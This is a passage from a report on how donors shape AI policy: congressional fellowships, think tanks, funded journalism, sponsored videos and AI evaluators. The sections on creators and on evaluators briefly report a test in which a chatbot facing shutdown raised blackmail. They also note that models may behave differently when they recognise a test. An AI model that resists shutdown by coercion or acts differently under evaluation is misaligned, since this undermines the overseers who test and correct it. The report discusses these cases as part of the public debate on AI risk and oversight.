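Politico found more than a dozen Horizon fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were working on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, each had one. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed requiring AI companies to have a licence, and his fellow had come straight from a job at OpenAI. Two fellows appear in photographs of a closed forum where senators met the heads of technology companies.

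Some of these fellows had little to do with AI bills. Young's office said its fellow mostly helped with his work on a biotechnology commission. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

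Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest or draft bills that might benefit their backers. He described the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". Open Philanthropy is not an AI company, but it had given OpenAI $30 million, Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior officer for AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine responded that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic and that it was "misguided" to think money motivated the funders or their grantees.

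Levine's reply answers only part of the objection. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked readers to imagine the American Israel Public Affairs Committee funding foreign policy experts for congressional offices through a foundation that was independent on paper. Many people would want to know about such an arrangement even if nobody got rich from it. Skaggs called for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". Horizon lists its fellows on its website, which is how Politico found some of them, but it is much harder to find out who funds them.

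Other critics worried about which problems Congress would notice. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on human extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, thought Congress would give AI "one shot" before moving on. A RAND spokesman said analysts could discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. Analysts can, but Venkatasubramanian was talking about Congress, where hearing time is scarce. The fellows' work does not fit the complaint very well. Zwetsloot's examples include a fellow who audited AI tools for equity and another who helped run a federal programme of free COVID tests.

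Raji also argued that licensing would protect the largest AI companies, because few others could comply. Levine answered that rules for the most powerful models would burden only companies with vast resources. Both could be right. Suppose a licence costs $10 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue could easily pay, but a start-up with $5 million could not. If the rule covers only very large models, the start-up pays nothing for now, as Levine said, but it would have to pay when it tried to build a model large enough to compete with the leaders, which is Raji's point.

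Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had urged Congress to adopt licensing, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed it because it "looks like picking winners". So if Open Philanthropy's network was promoting licensing to help the companies it had ties to, it was promoting a policy that one of them opposed.

### Who chooses the fellows

Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon does not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk or send fellows to particular offices. Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that gives a more mixed picture. It said the programme would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, but that candidates did not need any particular worldview. Horizon's later description of the fellowship leaves out the sentence about catastrophic risks.

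The offices choose their fellows, but only from people Horizon has already picked and trained. If most of the applicants worry about catastrophic AI, perhaps because they heard of the fellowship through groups that do, the offices will mostly get fellows who worry about it, even if Horizon never asks applicants for their views. Horizon refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policies, but that rule cannot prevent this selection effect, because a donor can be happy with the usual applicants without asking for anything. Horizon could test for the effect by asking its fellows and the finalists it rejected the same survey questions.

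There is some evidence that fellows' views vary. *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, a critical article in the Washington Examiner, nevertheless reports that some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against burdensome regulation.

Horizon's best defence is that Congress needs the help. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a review that recommends Horizon to donors, reports that fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs go into government. It also quotes Cruz as saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. Every fellow who had finished by the time of the review had stayed in policy or public service. Supporters count that as success, while the *Examiner* sees it as a way for the funder's influence to outlast the fellowship. Zwetsloot agrees with his critics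 on one point. He told Politico that he hoped for a day when government had enough experts of its own and programmes like his "are no longer necessary".

### Horizon since 2023

That day has not come, and Horizon has grown. It had placed more than 50 fellows by the time of the Founders Pledge review. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a notice for the 2027 fellowship, promises applicants a community of more than 100 other fellows and alumni. The *Examiner* reported that by late 2025 Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Fifteen is a small number in a Congress with 535 voting members, and most of Horizon's fellows have probably gone to agencies and think tanks instead. But a few fellows can matter a great deal if they work for the members who write the AI bills.

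Horizon fellows have also gone to the conservative Heritage Foundation, to centrist institutions such as the Brookings Institution and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, and to RAND. Heritage has no reason to help effective altruists, so its decision to take a fellow is stronger evidence in Horizon's favour than Horizon's own assurances. But hosts across the political spectrum can share a funder, as the Gates Foundation's grants to both conservative and liberal think tanks showed.

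Horizon told the *Examiner* that its "many donors" span the ideological spectrum. Its supporters in 2023 included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation. That year Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million, more than four times the $2.66 million Horizon spent in its first year as an independent organisation, so it may still depend heavily on one donor. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of the money came from Open Philanthropy.

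Tax filings do not settle the question either. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on those filings, lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust in 2024 and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. The next largest gift is $300,000. Both organisations manage donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors recommend gifts, and the public filings name only the manager. The $10.9 million could have come from Moskovitz and Tuna, from people who disagree with them, or from both. A lawmaker who wanted the disclosure Skaggs asked for would have to get it from Horizon.

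The *Examiner* came closest to tying a fellow to a bill in the case of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican. While he had a Horizon fellow, his office worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Many effective altruists support limits on chip exports, but so do national security hawks, and Banks's office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill. To test whether fellows change what offices do, a researcher would have to compare offices that got one with offices that asked for one and did not, because offices that want a fellow are already more interested in technology than most.

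### The Georgetown centre

Zwetsloot had come to Horizon from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that studies technology and national security. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million before it opened in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. Open Philanthropy supplied almost all of CSET's money in those years, so CSET's score on the concentration index was probably close to the maximum of 10,000. In 2023 CSET said that Open Philanthropy was still its largest donor but that CSET had "complete and independent discretion" over its research and recommendations. Its spokeswoman added that some of its researchers focus on the present harms of AI.

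CSET also supplied people to government. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and recruited Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), based on records obtained by the Washington Examiner, reports that Buchanan joined under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. Georgetown kept paying his salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed it monthly. Although CSET depended on Open Philanthropy's money, taxpayers paid for Buchanan's time at the White House. Cruz had described the Act as a way for agencies to get staff "at no cost", which was not true in this case.

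Buchanan helped design the limits on selling advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the new Trump administration to keep them. The *Examiner* presents this as a possible conflict of interest, because Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. The link is weak, because the first of the limits took effect in October 2022, more than two years before Anthropic's letter, and the limits had many supporters with no tie to the company. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

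### RAND and the 2023 executive order

Matheny left the White House and became chief executive of RAND, a think tank. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI, and in May it gave $10 million for biosecurity. Matheny could spend both grants as he saw fit. In September he became one of five members of a trust that helps oversee Anthropic. RAND said it had reviewed the position for conflicts of interest and that he had no financial stake.

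RAND's Matheny testified at a House Science Committee (2023) hearing in June. In September Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist who had worked with him in the White House, told a Senate subcommittee about the danger of AI in biological weapons. Senator Mitt Romney said afterwards that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, also testified at the Senate hearing. Open Philanthropy funded both RAND and CSET, so a senator reassured by the two men's agreement should have asked how likely they were to be wrong in the same ways.

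Politico obtained an email from 19 April 2023 in which Alstott attached a detailed plan for licensing AI. He said he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the email's recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he wanted it kept private because it was unfinished. He sent the email in the same month as the first grant, so he had probably formed his views before the money arrived, though he may have known it was coming.

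President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Section 4 required companies that built the most powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety tests. Politico reported in December that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, especially for that section. A RAND spokesman said it had made initial recommendations for some provisions, and DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes him saying that RAND's job is to do research and then share it. But Matheny had told colleagues at an internal meeting that October that RAND's analyses had "informed" a major executive action expected the next week. According to Liberty Nation, a conservative website, an AI researcher told Politico that RAND had become an "influence operation" because it proposed key provisions instead of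 helping the administration with its own priorities.

In a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz wrote that the order included all six policy recommendations from Alstott's testimony to the Senate. This is a good reason to think RAND affected the order, but it is not evidence that Open Philanthropy affected RAND, because Cruz does not point to a recommendation that RAND's experts changed after the grants. Alstott and Matheny were already known as effective altruists, and the grants gave them more staff and time to develop ideas they probably already held.

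### The Science Committee's letter

On 14 December 2023 Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Science Committee, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency setting up an AI Safety Institute. Four subcommittee leaders, two from each party, also signed the letter, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023).

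NIST staff had told the committee on 2 November that they planned to give research grants to two outside groups with no apparent competition or public notice. The six members objected, and complained that outside groups in AI safety often "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims". They told NIST to hold anyone it funded to the usual scientific standards.

The letter did not name the groups. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, a Politico report, identified one as RAND, citing two anonymous sources. The members had cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of research without academic peer review. One of the sources, who worked on policy at a large technology company, said members and staff were uneasy about RAND's tie to Open Philanthropy. That source's employer may well have had its own interest in how NIST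 would judge AI models. The members' published complaints concerned competition, openness and scientific quality, which would have applied equally to a group with no private donors. NIST said it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions.

The members' next steps also suggest that they did not object to the subject. In January 2024 Senators Young, Heinrich, Rounds and Maria Cantwell asked for $10 million to set up the institute, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024). In February three signers of the December letter, Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte, joined a House request for the same amount, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). All four senators had hosted a Horizon fellow, Cantwell in the committee she chaired and the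 others in their own offices. A critic could call that influence, but three of the four were already leading the Senate's work on AI, and the House request came from both parties, including members who had just criticized the agency.

### Fellows paid for by companies

Technology companies have also helped fund congressional fellows. Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped fund AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which has run congressional fellowships since the 1970s. Levine and Zwetsloot had both mentioned AAAS in October, when they defended Horizon as one of several such programmes.

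Stretton's rule would keep both groups of fellows away from AI bills. The case against the company-funded fellows is clearer, because their sponsors sell the products that Congress wants to regulate. Having five sponsors helps a little, since Nvidia and OpenAI can want different things from a bill on chip exports, but none of the five has much reason to want strict rules for the whole industry. The AAAS name may also make the companies' money harder to notice, because most people would associate a scientific society with scientists, as the volunteers in Besley's experiments may have done with the Union of Concerned Scientists.

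Something similar happened at the White House. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and a large investor in AI, indirectly paid a staff member of the president's science office who later became the office's chief of staff. Venkatasubramanian said Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook".

Fellowships cost much less than corporate lobbying. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. That is about 23 times the cost of Horizon's first group of fellows. Unlike fellows, though, lobbyists have to register and report their clients, and they do not work in senators' offices.

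### What lawmakers did about it

Offices kept taking fellows after Politico's story appeared. The Senate Commerce Committee had already hired its fellow as a permanent employee by then, and Banks's office took one later. Reports on Horizon since 2023 do not name any office that sent a fellow away because of the funding, though some offices may have decided not to ask for one without leaving any record of it.

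Cruz, who has led the Republicans on that same committee, is the clearest case of a lawmaker using funding as a reason to reject advice. In July 2024 he wrote to four federal agencies asking for the names and duties of staff on loan from outside organisations, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin*. The announcement accuses large technology companies of paying for the staff, but the two funders it names, Schmidt and Moskovitz, are individuals who gave through philanthropies. In September he demanded that RAND explain its part in the executive order. Late that year he asked the Justice Department whether foreign groups had failed to register as foreign agents, and singled out a British research centre in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*.

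None of these letters concerned the fellows in Congress's own offices. Cruz also rejected RAND's proposals because he thought the executive order would restrict speech and protect the largest companies, and he attacked RAND for its contracts with the Department of Homeland Security as well as its grants from Open Philanthropy. After he became chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee in 2025, he investigated the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, over its use of *federal* grants while it promoted state AI laws, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds*. Replacing philanthropic money with public money would not have satisfied him. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and would surely have done so whoever had paid for RAND's research.

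In 2026 some members turned their attention to foreign money. In July six House Republicans asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked groups that oppose AI infrastructure. Their letter (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026) names neither Horizon nor Coefficient. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes attacks on effective altruism by name that September, but these came from administration officials, not members of Congress.

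Nobody seems to have checked whether committees changed their witnesses after October 2023. Reckhow and Tompkins-Stange's method for teacher quality would work here too. A researcher would count the witnesses from organisations funded by Open Philanthropy at every AI hearing in the two years before and the two years after that month. The count would need the same caution as theirs, because Open Philanthropy has since funded many more groups.

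The critics' larger predictions have not come true so far. Congress has not passed a licensing law, and fellows have not turned its AI work into a debate about extinction alone. Because Congress passes few technology laws, this is weak evidence that the critics were wrong about influence, but it is stronger evidence against the claim that a billionaire's network had taken over.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was one of the six House members who signed the July letter. He also wants AI companies to report dangerous incidents and to be able to shut their models down, so he evidently distrusts some of the money in the AI debate without dismissing the risks. In October he advertised for an AI fellow to join his staff when the new Congress begins in January 2027. Irwin (2026) reported in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* that no other House member appeared to employ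 anyone who worked only on AI. House members usually get technical advice from committee staff, most of whom are hired by the majority party, so the party that controls the House chooses most of its few AI experts.

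## Journalists: funded reporters, quoted experts and paid creators

House members without an AI specialist on their staff still follow the news, and donors now pay for some of its AI coverage. A donor can pay a reporter's salary, fund the expert the reporter quotes, or sponsor a video by someone with a large following.

### The Tarbell Center

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit founded in 2022, places reporters in established newsrooms and pays their salaries. Fellows train remotely full-time for three months, then report for a host outlet for nine. Salaries run from $75,000 to $120,000, and up to $135,000 for senior fellows, according to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*. Hosts have included Bloomberg, Time, The Verge, the Los Angeles Times, the Guardian, NBC News, CBS News and MIT Technology Review. The center had 7 fellows in 2024 and 16 in 2025, according to the Washington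 Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. A full-time reporter whose salary someone else pays is attractive to editors in a shrinking industry. NBC News took on its fellow a month before it announced large layoffs in October 2025.

Editors interview the fellows before taking them, but the centre has already interviewed applicants and given them a work test, so it shapes the pool much as Horizon does for congressional offices. It says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment." That standard is fair but hard to apply neutrally, because people in this field disagree about what there is to understand. In an appeal to donors on the fundraising site Manifund, Tarbell listed journalists' scepticism that transformative AI could arrive within 20 years as one of the obstacles to good coverage. An applicant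 who shared that scepticism might strike the selectors as someone who didn't understand AI. The centre does recruit outside its own circle, though. Its notice on the job board of the National Association of Black Journalists, *Tarbell Fellow* (2025), drew about 55,000 views.

Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists $26 million from 11 donors to the center since 2022. Coefficient gave 89 percent of it and Jaan Tallinn 8 percent, which makes the concentration index about 7,970, not far below Epoch's 9,140. The Future of Life Institute gave $150,000, or 0.6 percent. The database relies on public sources and may miss unannounced gifts.

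In *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, Abu-Fadel (2026) reports that Cillian Crosson, the centre's executive director, describes two firewalls, one between the donors and the centre and one between the centre and the newsrooms. Fellows answer to their host's editors. The centre names every donor who gives more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to disclose its support. Because this is only a request, what readers learn about the funding depends on the newsroom.

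These rules are fairly strict by the standards of the trade. Report for America, which also helps newsrooms pay for reporters, leaves editorial control with the host too, but it lets donors stay anonymous and names other donors of $5,000 or more only on request, according to its *Fundraising Guidelines*. Principles for donor-funded news published by the American Press Institute advise newsrooms to review money for a particular beat before accepting it, especially if the funder has an interest in related policy, as Coefficient plainly does. Tarbell's firewalls do not cover this kind of review.

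In October 2026 the centre began to pay newsrooms as well as reporters. It will give out $10 million by the end of 2027, according to *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026), published by the news site Semafor. Over the previous four years it had committed only about $400,000 in grants, none larger than $20,000. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) reports that the first two new grants went to *Machine Gods*, a video show by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton made in partnership with NPR ($480,000), and to NPR's Power and Influence team ($250,000). Newton's newsletter, Platformer, had worked with the centre before, and Roose told Semafor that the centre had not interfered in editorial decisions. Newton was also one of the journalists on the panel that judged the centre's smaller reporting grants, according to Creative Writing News. He is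 an obvious person to fund for a show about AI, but giving one of the first large grants to a judge's own show does not help the centre look neutral.

The Tarbell centre also publishes Transformer, the outlet that reported on the insularity of the AI safety field. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* sets out the outlet's premise that transformative AI may be close and could pose risks to the whole of society. Staff may not own AI funds or shares in companies they cover, and reporters may not cover an AI company that employs their spouse. Friendships do not count as conflicts of interest, which is a sizeable gap in a field where so many people know each other.

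Transformer follows its own disclosure rule. *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reported that one campaign group had spent more than 500 words criticising Open Philanthropy, and disclosed in the same passage that Open Philanthropy was Transformer's main funder. Transformer has also criticised its own side of the debate, in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*.

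### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

On 15 October 2025 NBC News reported in *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas in the company's legal battle with Elon Musk. The groups said the subpoenas were overly broad and a form of intimidation. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow.

Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reported that OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, not about the reporting. OpenAI's representatives pointed out that the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, helps fund Tarbell. NBC then quietly added a disclosure. OpenAI declined to comment to Tani. Crosson said the company was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing the findings.

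OpenAI was right about the disclosure, which NBC should have included from the start because early readers never saw it. But the note, as Tani and the Examiner describe it, covered the donor that gave 0.6 percent of Tarbell's listed money. Coefficient gave 89 percent, and its main donors hold a large stake in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival. Newsrooms usually disclose a tie to someone who appears in the story, and by that rule NBC chose the right donor, but a reader of a damaging story about OpenAI would probably rather know about the Anthropic stake.

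Semafor took a Tarbell fellow earlier in 2025 and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani thinks editors should hesitate before accepting journalists paid by an organisation with an ideological point of view, though he credits the fellows with real scoops, some positive about AI and some critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The Examiner's charge

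The Washington Examiner made a broader accusation on 17 September 2026. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) reported that allies of Anthropic back organisations that warn about AI's possible harms. In response to an earlier Examiner article about Tarbell's fellows and donors, Crosson had told the newspaper that the centre "maintains strict editorial independence from all funders and donors" and that its fellows and their hosts have complete autonomy from it.

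That answer addresses who controls the stories, but the Examiner's complaint is largely about who the donors are, and it has a point. Coefficient and Tallinn supplied 97 percent of the money in Manifund's database, and both Tallinn and Coefficient's main donors were early investors in Anthropic. Still, "allies" is a loose word for Moskovitz, who has publicly expressed doubts about the company's pace.

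The evidence that the money tilts the coverage is much weaker. For its earlier article, the Examiner reviewed what the 2025 fellows had published and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. Its examples include deepfakes, cheating, biased models, chatbots that might encourage self-harm, and the energy use of data centres, all subjects that any AI reporter covers. Critics of effective altruism, such as Deborah Raji, accuse the movement of crowding out several of these subjects with talk of extinction. The Examiner also did not compare the fellows with other reporters on the same desks, so its review cannot show that their choice of subjects was unusual.

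There is a little evidence on the fellows' accuracy. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo, whom several fellows have interviewed, wrote on Manifund that their articles had far fewer factual errors than those of the average journalist he deals with, and that their questions were often critical. He was recommending a $10,000 grant to Tarbell at the time, and he works on the risks that its donors worry about, so he is a sympathetic source. Still, factual errors are easy to point out, and OpenAI named none in its complaint, as Tani describes it, nor did the Examiner in its review of the 2025 stories.

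### Do donors change the story or the subject?

Researchers have studied this question in foreign news, which foundations have funded for longer than AI coverage. For a 2019 study in *Journalism Studies*, Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright interviewed journalists at nonprofit international outlets and people at the foundations that fund them. They found that the foundations did not try to influence the content of stories directly, but that the funding still changed the work. Journalists took on new tasks unrelated to editing or reporting, and they produced longer pieces on a small number of themes outside the day's news.

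AI journalism fits that description quite well. Tarbell's $10 million fund publishes a list of priorities that includes the leading AI companies, lobbying and campaign finance, AI policy, incidents, China and the labour market. A newsroom that wants a grant has a reason to propose a topic on the list, so the fund can influence coverage without anyone at Tarbell editing a draft.

Another funder, the Pulitzer Center, supports reporting on a different list of topics. *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* introduces nine journalists who will each receive up to $25,000 from the centre to investigate subjects such as data centres, surveillance and the models governments use to make decisions. The centre accuses large technology companies of capturing the media with grants and of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". For the first time, each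 fellow must also carry out an "impact plan" to get the findings to people who could use them, an example of the extra work that Scott, Bunce and Wright described. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British nonprofit newsroom, has hosted Tarbell fellows and now also has a reporter on the Pulitzer fellowship, which is probably healthier than relying on either funder alone.

Companies also give newsrooms money, but to help them use AI, whereas Tarbell's money helps them report on it. OpenAI is adding $10 million to the Lenfest Institute's AI fellowship programme for local news, half in cash and half in credits for its own products, and is the only funder of this round, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*. If this money affected coverage, the effect would be unwritten stories about OpenAI, which are much harder to find than articles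 by a funded fellow.

The 2019 study is a limited guide. Journalists and foundation officers both have reasons to say the money did not affect the stories, and a reporter may not notice that she has dropped an idea the funder would dislike. The outlets in the study also depended largely on grants, while a Tarbell fellow often works for a commercial newsroom that would have covered AI anyway. If the editor moves another reporter off AI when the fellow arrives, the amount of AI coverage may hardly change.

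Even so, in both the research and the Tarbell evidence, donors' most visible effect is on which subjects journalists cover. Someone who reads ten accurate articles about AI agents escaping their developers' control and one about hiring software may misjudge which problem more people have encountered.

### How reporters choose and label experts

Most AI stories quote outside experts, regardless of who pays the reporter. A reporter on a deadline wants someone who knows the subject, speaks plainly and answers the phone. Few people meet all of these conditions on a technical subject, so reporters quote the same people repeatedly, and small research groups that reply within the hour are quoted often. Tarbell's fellows probably start a list of contacts before their first day in the newsroom, because their training includes guest lectures and a week-long summit with outside speakers.

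The expert then gets a short label, usually a job and an institution. Readers may also learn whether a think tank is conservative or liberal, but they seldom learn who funds it.

In 2023 the Quincy Institute, a think tank that argues for a more restrained American foreign policy, counted how often the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal cited think tanks in articles about American military support for Ukraine. Think tanks with money from the defence industry received 85 percent of the mentions, and the newspapers almost never told readers about that money. George Soros and Charles Koch both backed Quincy's founding, and the institute was on one side of the argument about Ukraine, but the articles are public, so anyone can repeat the count.

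The count is good evidence that labels were missing, but weaker evidence that reporters favoured the industry, because that depends on what share of think tanks take its money. If four in five of the large foreign policy think tanks do, a reporter who chose among them at random would cite funded ones 80 percent of the time. The count also does not show that the funded experts were wrong, or that they would have said something else with other donors.

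Nobody appears to have published a similar count for AI, though it would not be hard to do. A researcher could take a year of articles on AI policy from the same three newspapers, list every outside expert, look up the donors to each expert's institution, and record whether the article mentioned those donors. Choosing a baseline would be harder, because the share of specialists with Coefficient funding varies so much by subject.

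A fair count would also have to include company money, which is harder to trace. Safety donors are fairly easy to identify because databases like Manifund's list their grants. But when a professor's laboratory runs on a technology company's free computing power, most articles don't mention it. Such a count would therefore tend to show more unlabelled Coefficient money than unlabelled company money, even if the company money were more common.

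Sometimes reporters can't label an expert's funding because the expert doesn't know where it came from. In *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work*, Wilkins reported for the technology site Futurism that nonprofits had learned only later that OpenAI had funded their work. If a reporter had asked one of these groups about its funders before then, the group would have given a wrong answer in good faith.

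Labels also depend on the writer to apply them each time. The New York Times had promised that its columnist Nicholas Kristof would disclose when someone he reported on had donated to his campaign for governor of Oregon. In June 2026, *New York Times’ Kristof quoted former campaign donors in columns* (Tani, 2026) reported that he had quoted such donors. A reporter covering AI would have to keep track of many more ties, most of them between other people.

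It is also hard to decide what a label should say. Both "Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group" and "Epoch AI, which gets most of its donations from a foundation whose main donors hold shares in Anthropic" are accurate. Most readers will not recognise the name Coefficient Giving, so they would learn little from a label with only the name, but the longer version could lead them to dismiss data that may be good. For an article that quotes several experts, it might be more useful to say when they share a funder. Three experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide only as much information as 1.5 independent ones, and hardly any reader will work that out from three separate affiliations.

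### Sponsored videos

Some campaigners now pay video creators instead of waiting for press coverage. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of superintelligent AI, drew just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. An episode it sponsored on SciShow, a popular science channel, drew 1.8 million, and another paid collaboration drew 1.6 million. Transformer described a campaign group's criticism of Open Philanthropy, and that group may be ControlAI, since the "direct institutional plan" in the passage is ControlAI's. If so, its videos don't fit well with the theory that one donor runs the whole safety campaign.

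Other groups pay for a steady supply of content. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects since launching a digital media programme, and its application form gives a planned budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required 60 percent of their output in that time to cover AI's effects on society. Those effects include workplace automation as well as catastrophe, so a fellow could meet the quota without mentioning extinction. Still, no newsroom could accept such a quota from a donor. Tarbell places its fellows on an AI beat but does not set how many stories they must write on a particular theme.

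The sponsors do not seem to require creators to agree with their message. Hank Green, the YouTube star behind the sponsored SciShow episode, said in a statement that he leans towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", and that he wants to give viewers a range of opinions. Viewers who trust him on chemistry may still have taken the episode as his own judgment of the danger, much as Hovland and Weiss's students accepted an argument more readily when it was attributed to Oppenheimer.

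Creators can face stronger pressure from their audience than from their sponsors. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic test in which a chatbot facing shutdown raised the possibility of blackmail. The video did poorly at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. He didn't need a donor to ask for that change, and a creator paid only by advertising would have had the same reason to make it.

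A campaign against a chip bill was harder to trace. In January 2026 more than a dozen conservative influencers posted similar attacks on the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would block sales of advanced AI chips to China. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, pointed to the similarities as a sign of coordination and asked whether someone was paying, but he did not show that anyone was. Influencers also copy each other for free, and people in the same party often share talking points. Johnston is not neutral, since he runs the Midas Project, one of the nonprofits that OpenAI subpoenaed. Chip sellers such as Nvidia had the most to lose from the bill, which gave them a motive but does not show that they paid for the posts.

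Judging by the public record so far, the safety groups have been more open. ControlAI's chief executive discussed the sponsorships with a reporter, Green acknowledged his, and the Future of Life Institute published its budget. But these disclosures were made to journalists, and viewers need them in the video. American law may not help much, because the Federal Trade Commission's rules on paid endorsements are about products and services and do not clearly cover a video that argues for a policy.

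Even when a video names its sponsor, viewers may not learn who the donors are. Build American AI is a nonprofit whose director attacks what he calls "AI doomerism", according to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. Transformer noted that the group gets money from an industry super PAC and almost certainly has other donors it does not name. If an influencer credited a video to Build American AI, viewers still could not tell which companies or investors had paid for it.

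In its article on the safety groups' videos, the Inquirer disclosed that the Washington Post has a content partnership with OpenAI, but did not disclose its own link to the company through its owner, the Lenfest Institute.

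## Evaluators: who pays the groups that test AI models

A group that tests AI models can depend on an AI company without ever taking its money, because only the company can let it use an unreleased model or see what went wrong internally. A newspaper, by contrast, can cover a company that refuses to talk to it. More people will soon rely on these testing groups, as California and dozens of countries want to make AI audits compulsory, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

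### What evaluators need from companies

Evaluators need access to the models they test, but until recently companies often gave them only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. The behaviour behind July's attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so no test of the final model could have caught it. Some dangers also depend on how a company uses and monitors a model internally, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper, so it would benefit if companies agreed, but the Hugging Face example strongly supports its argument.

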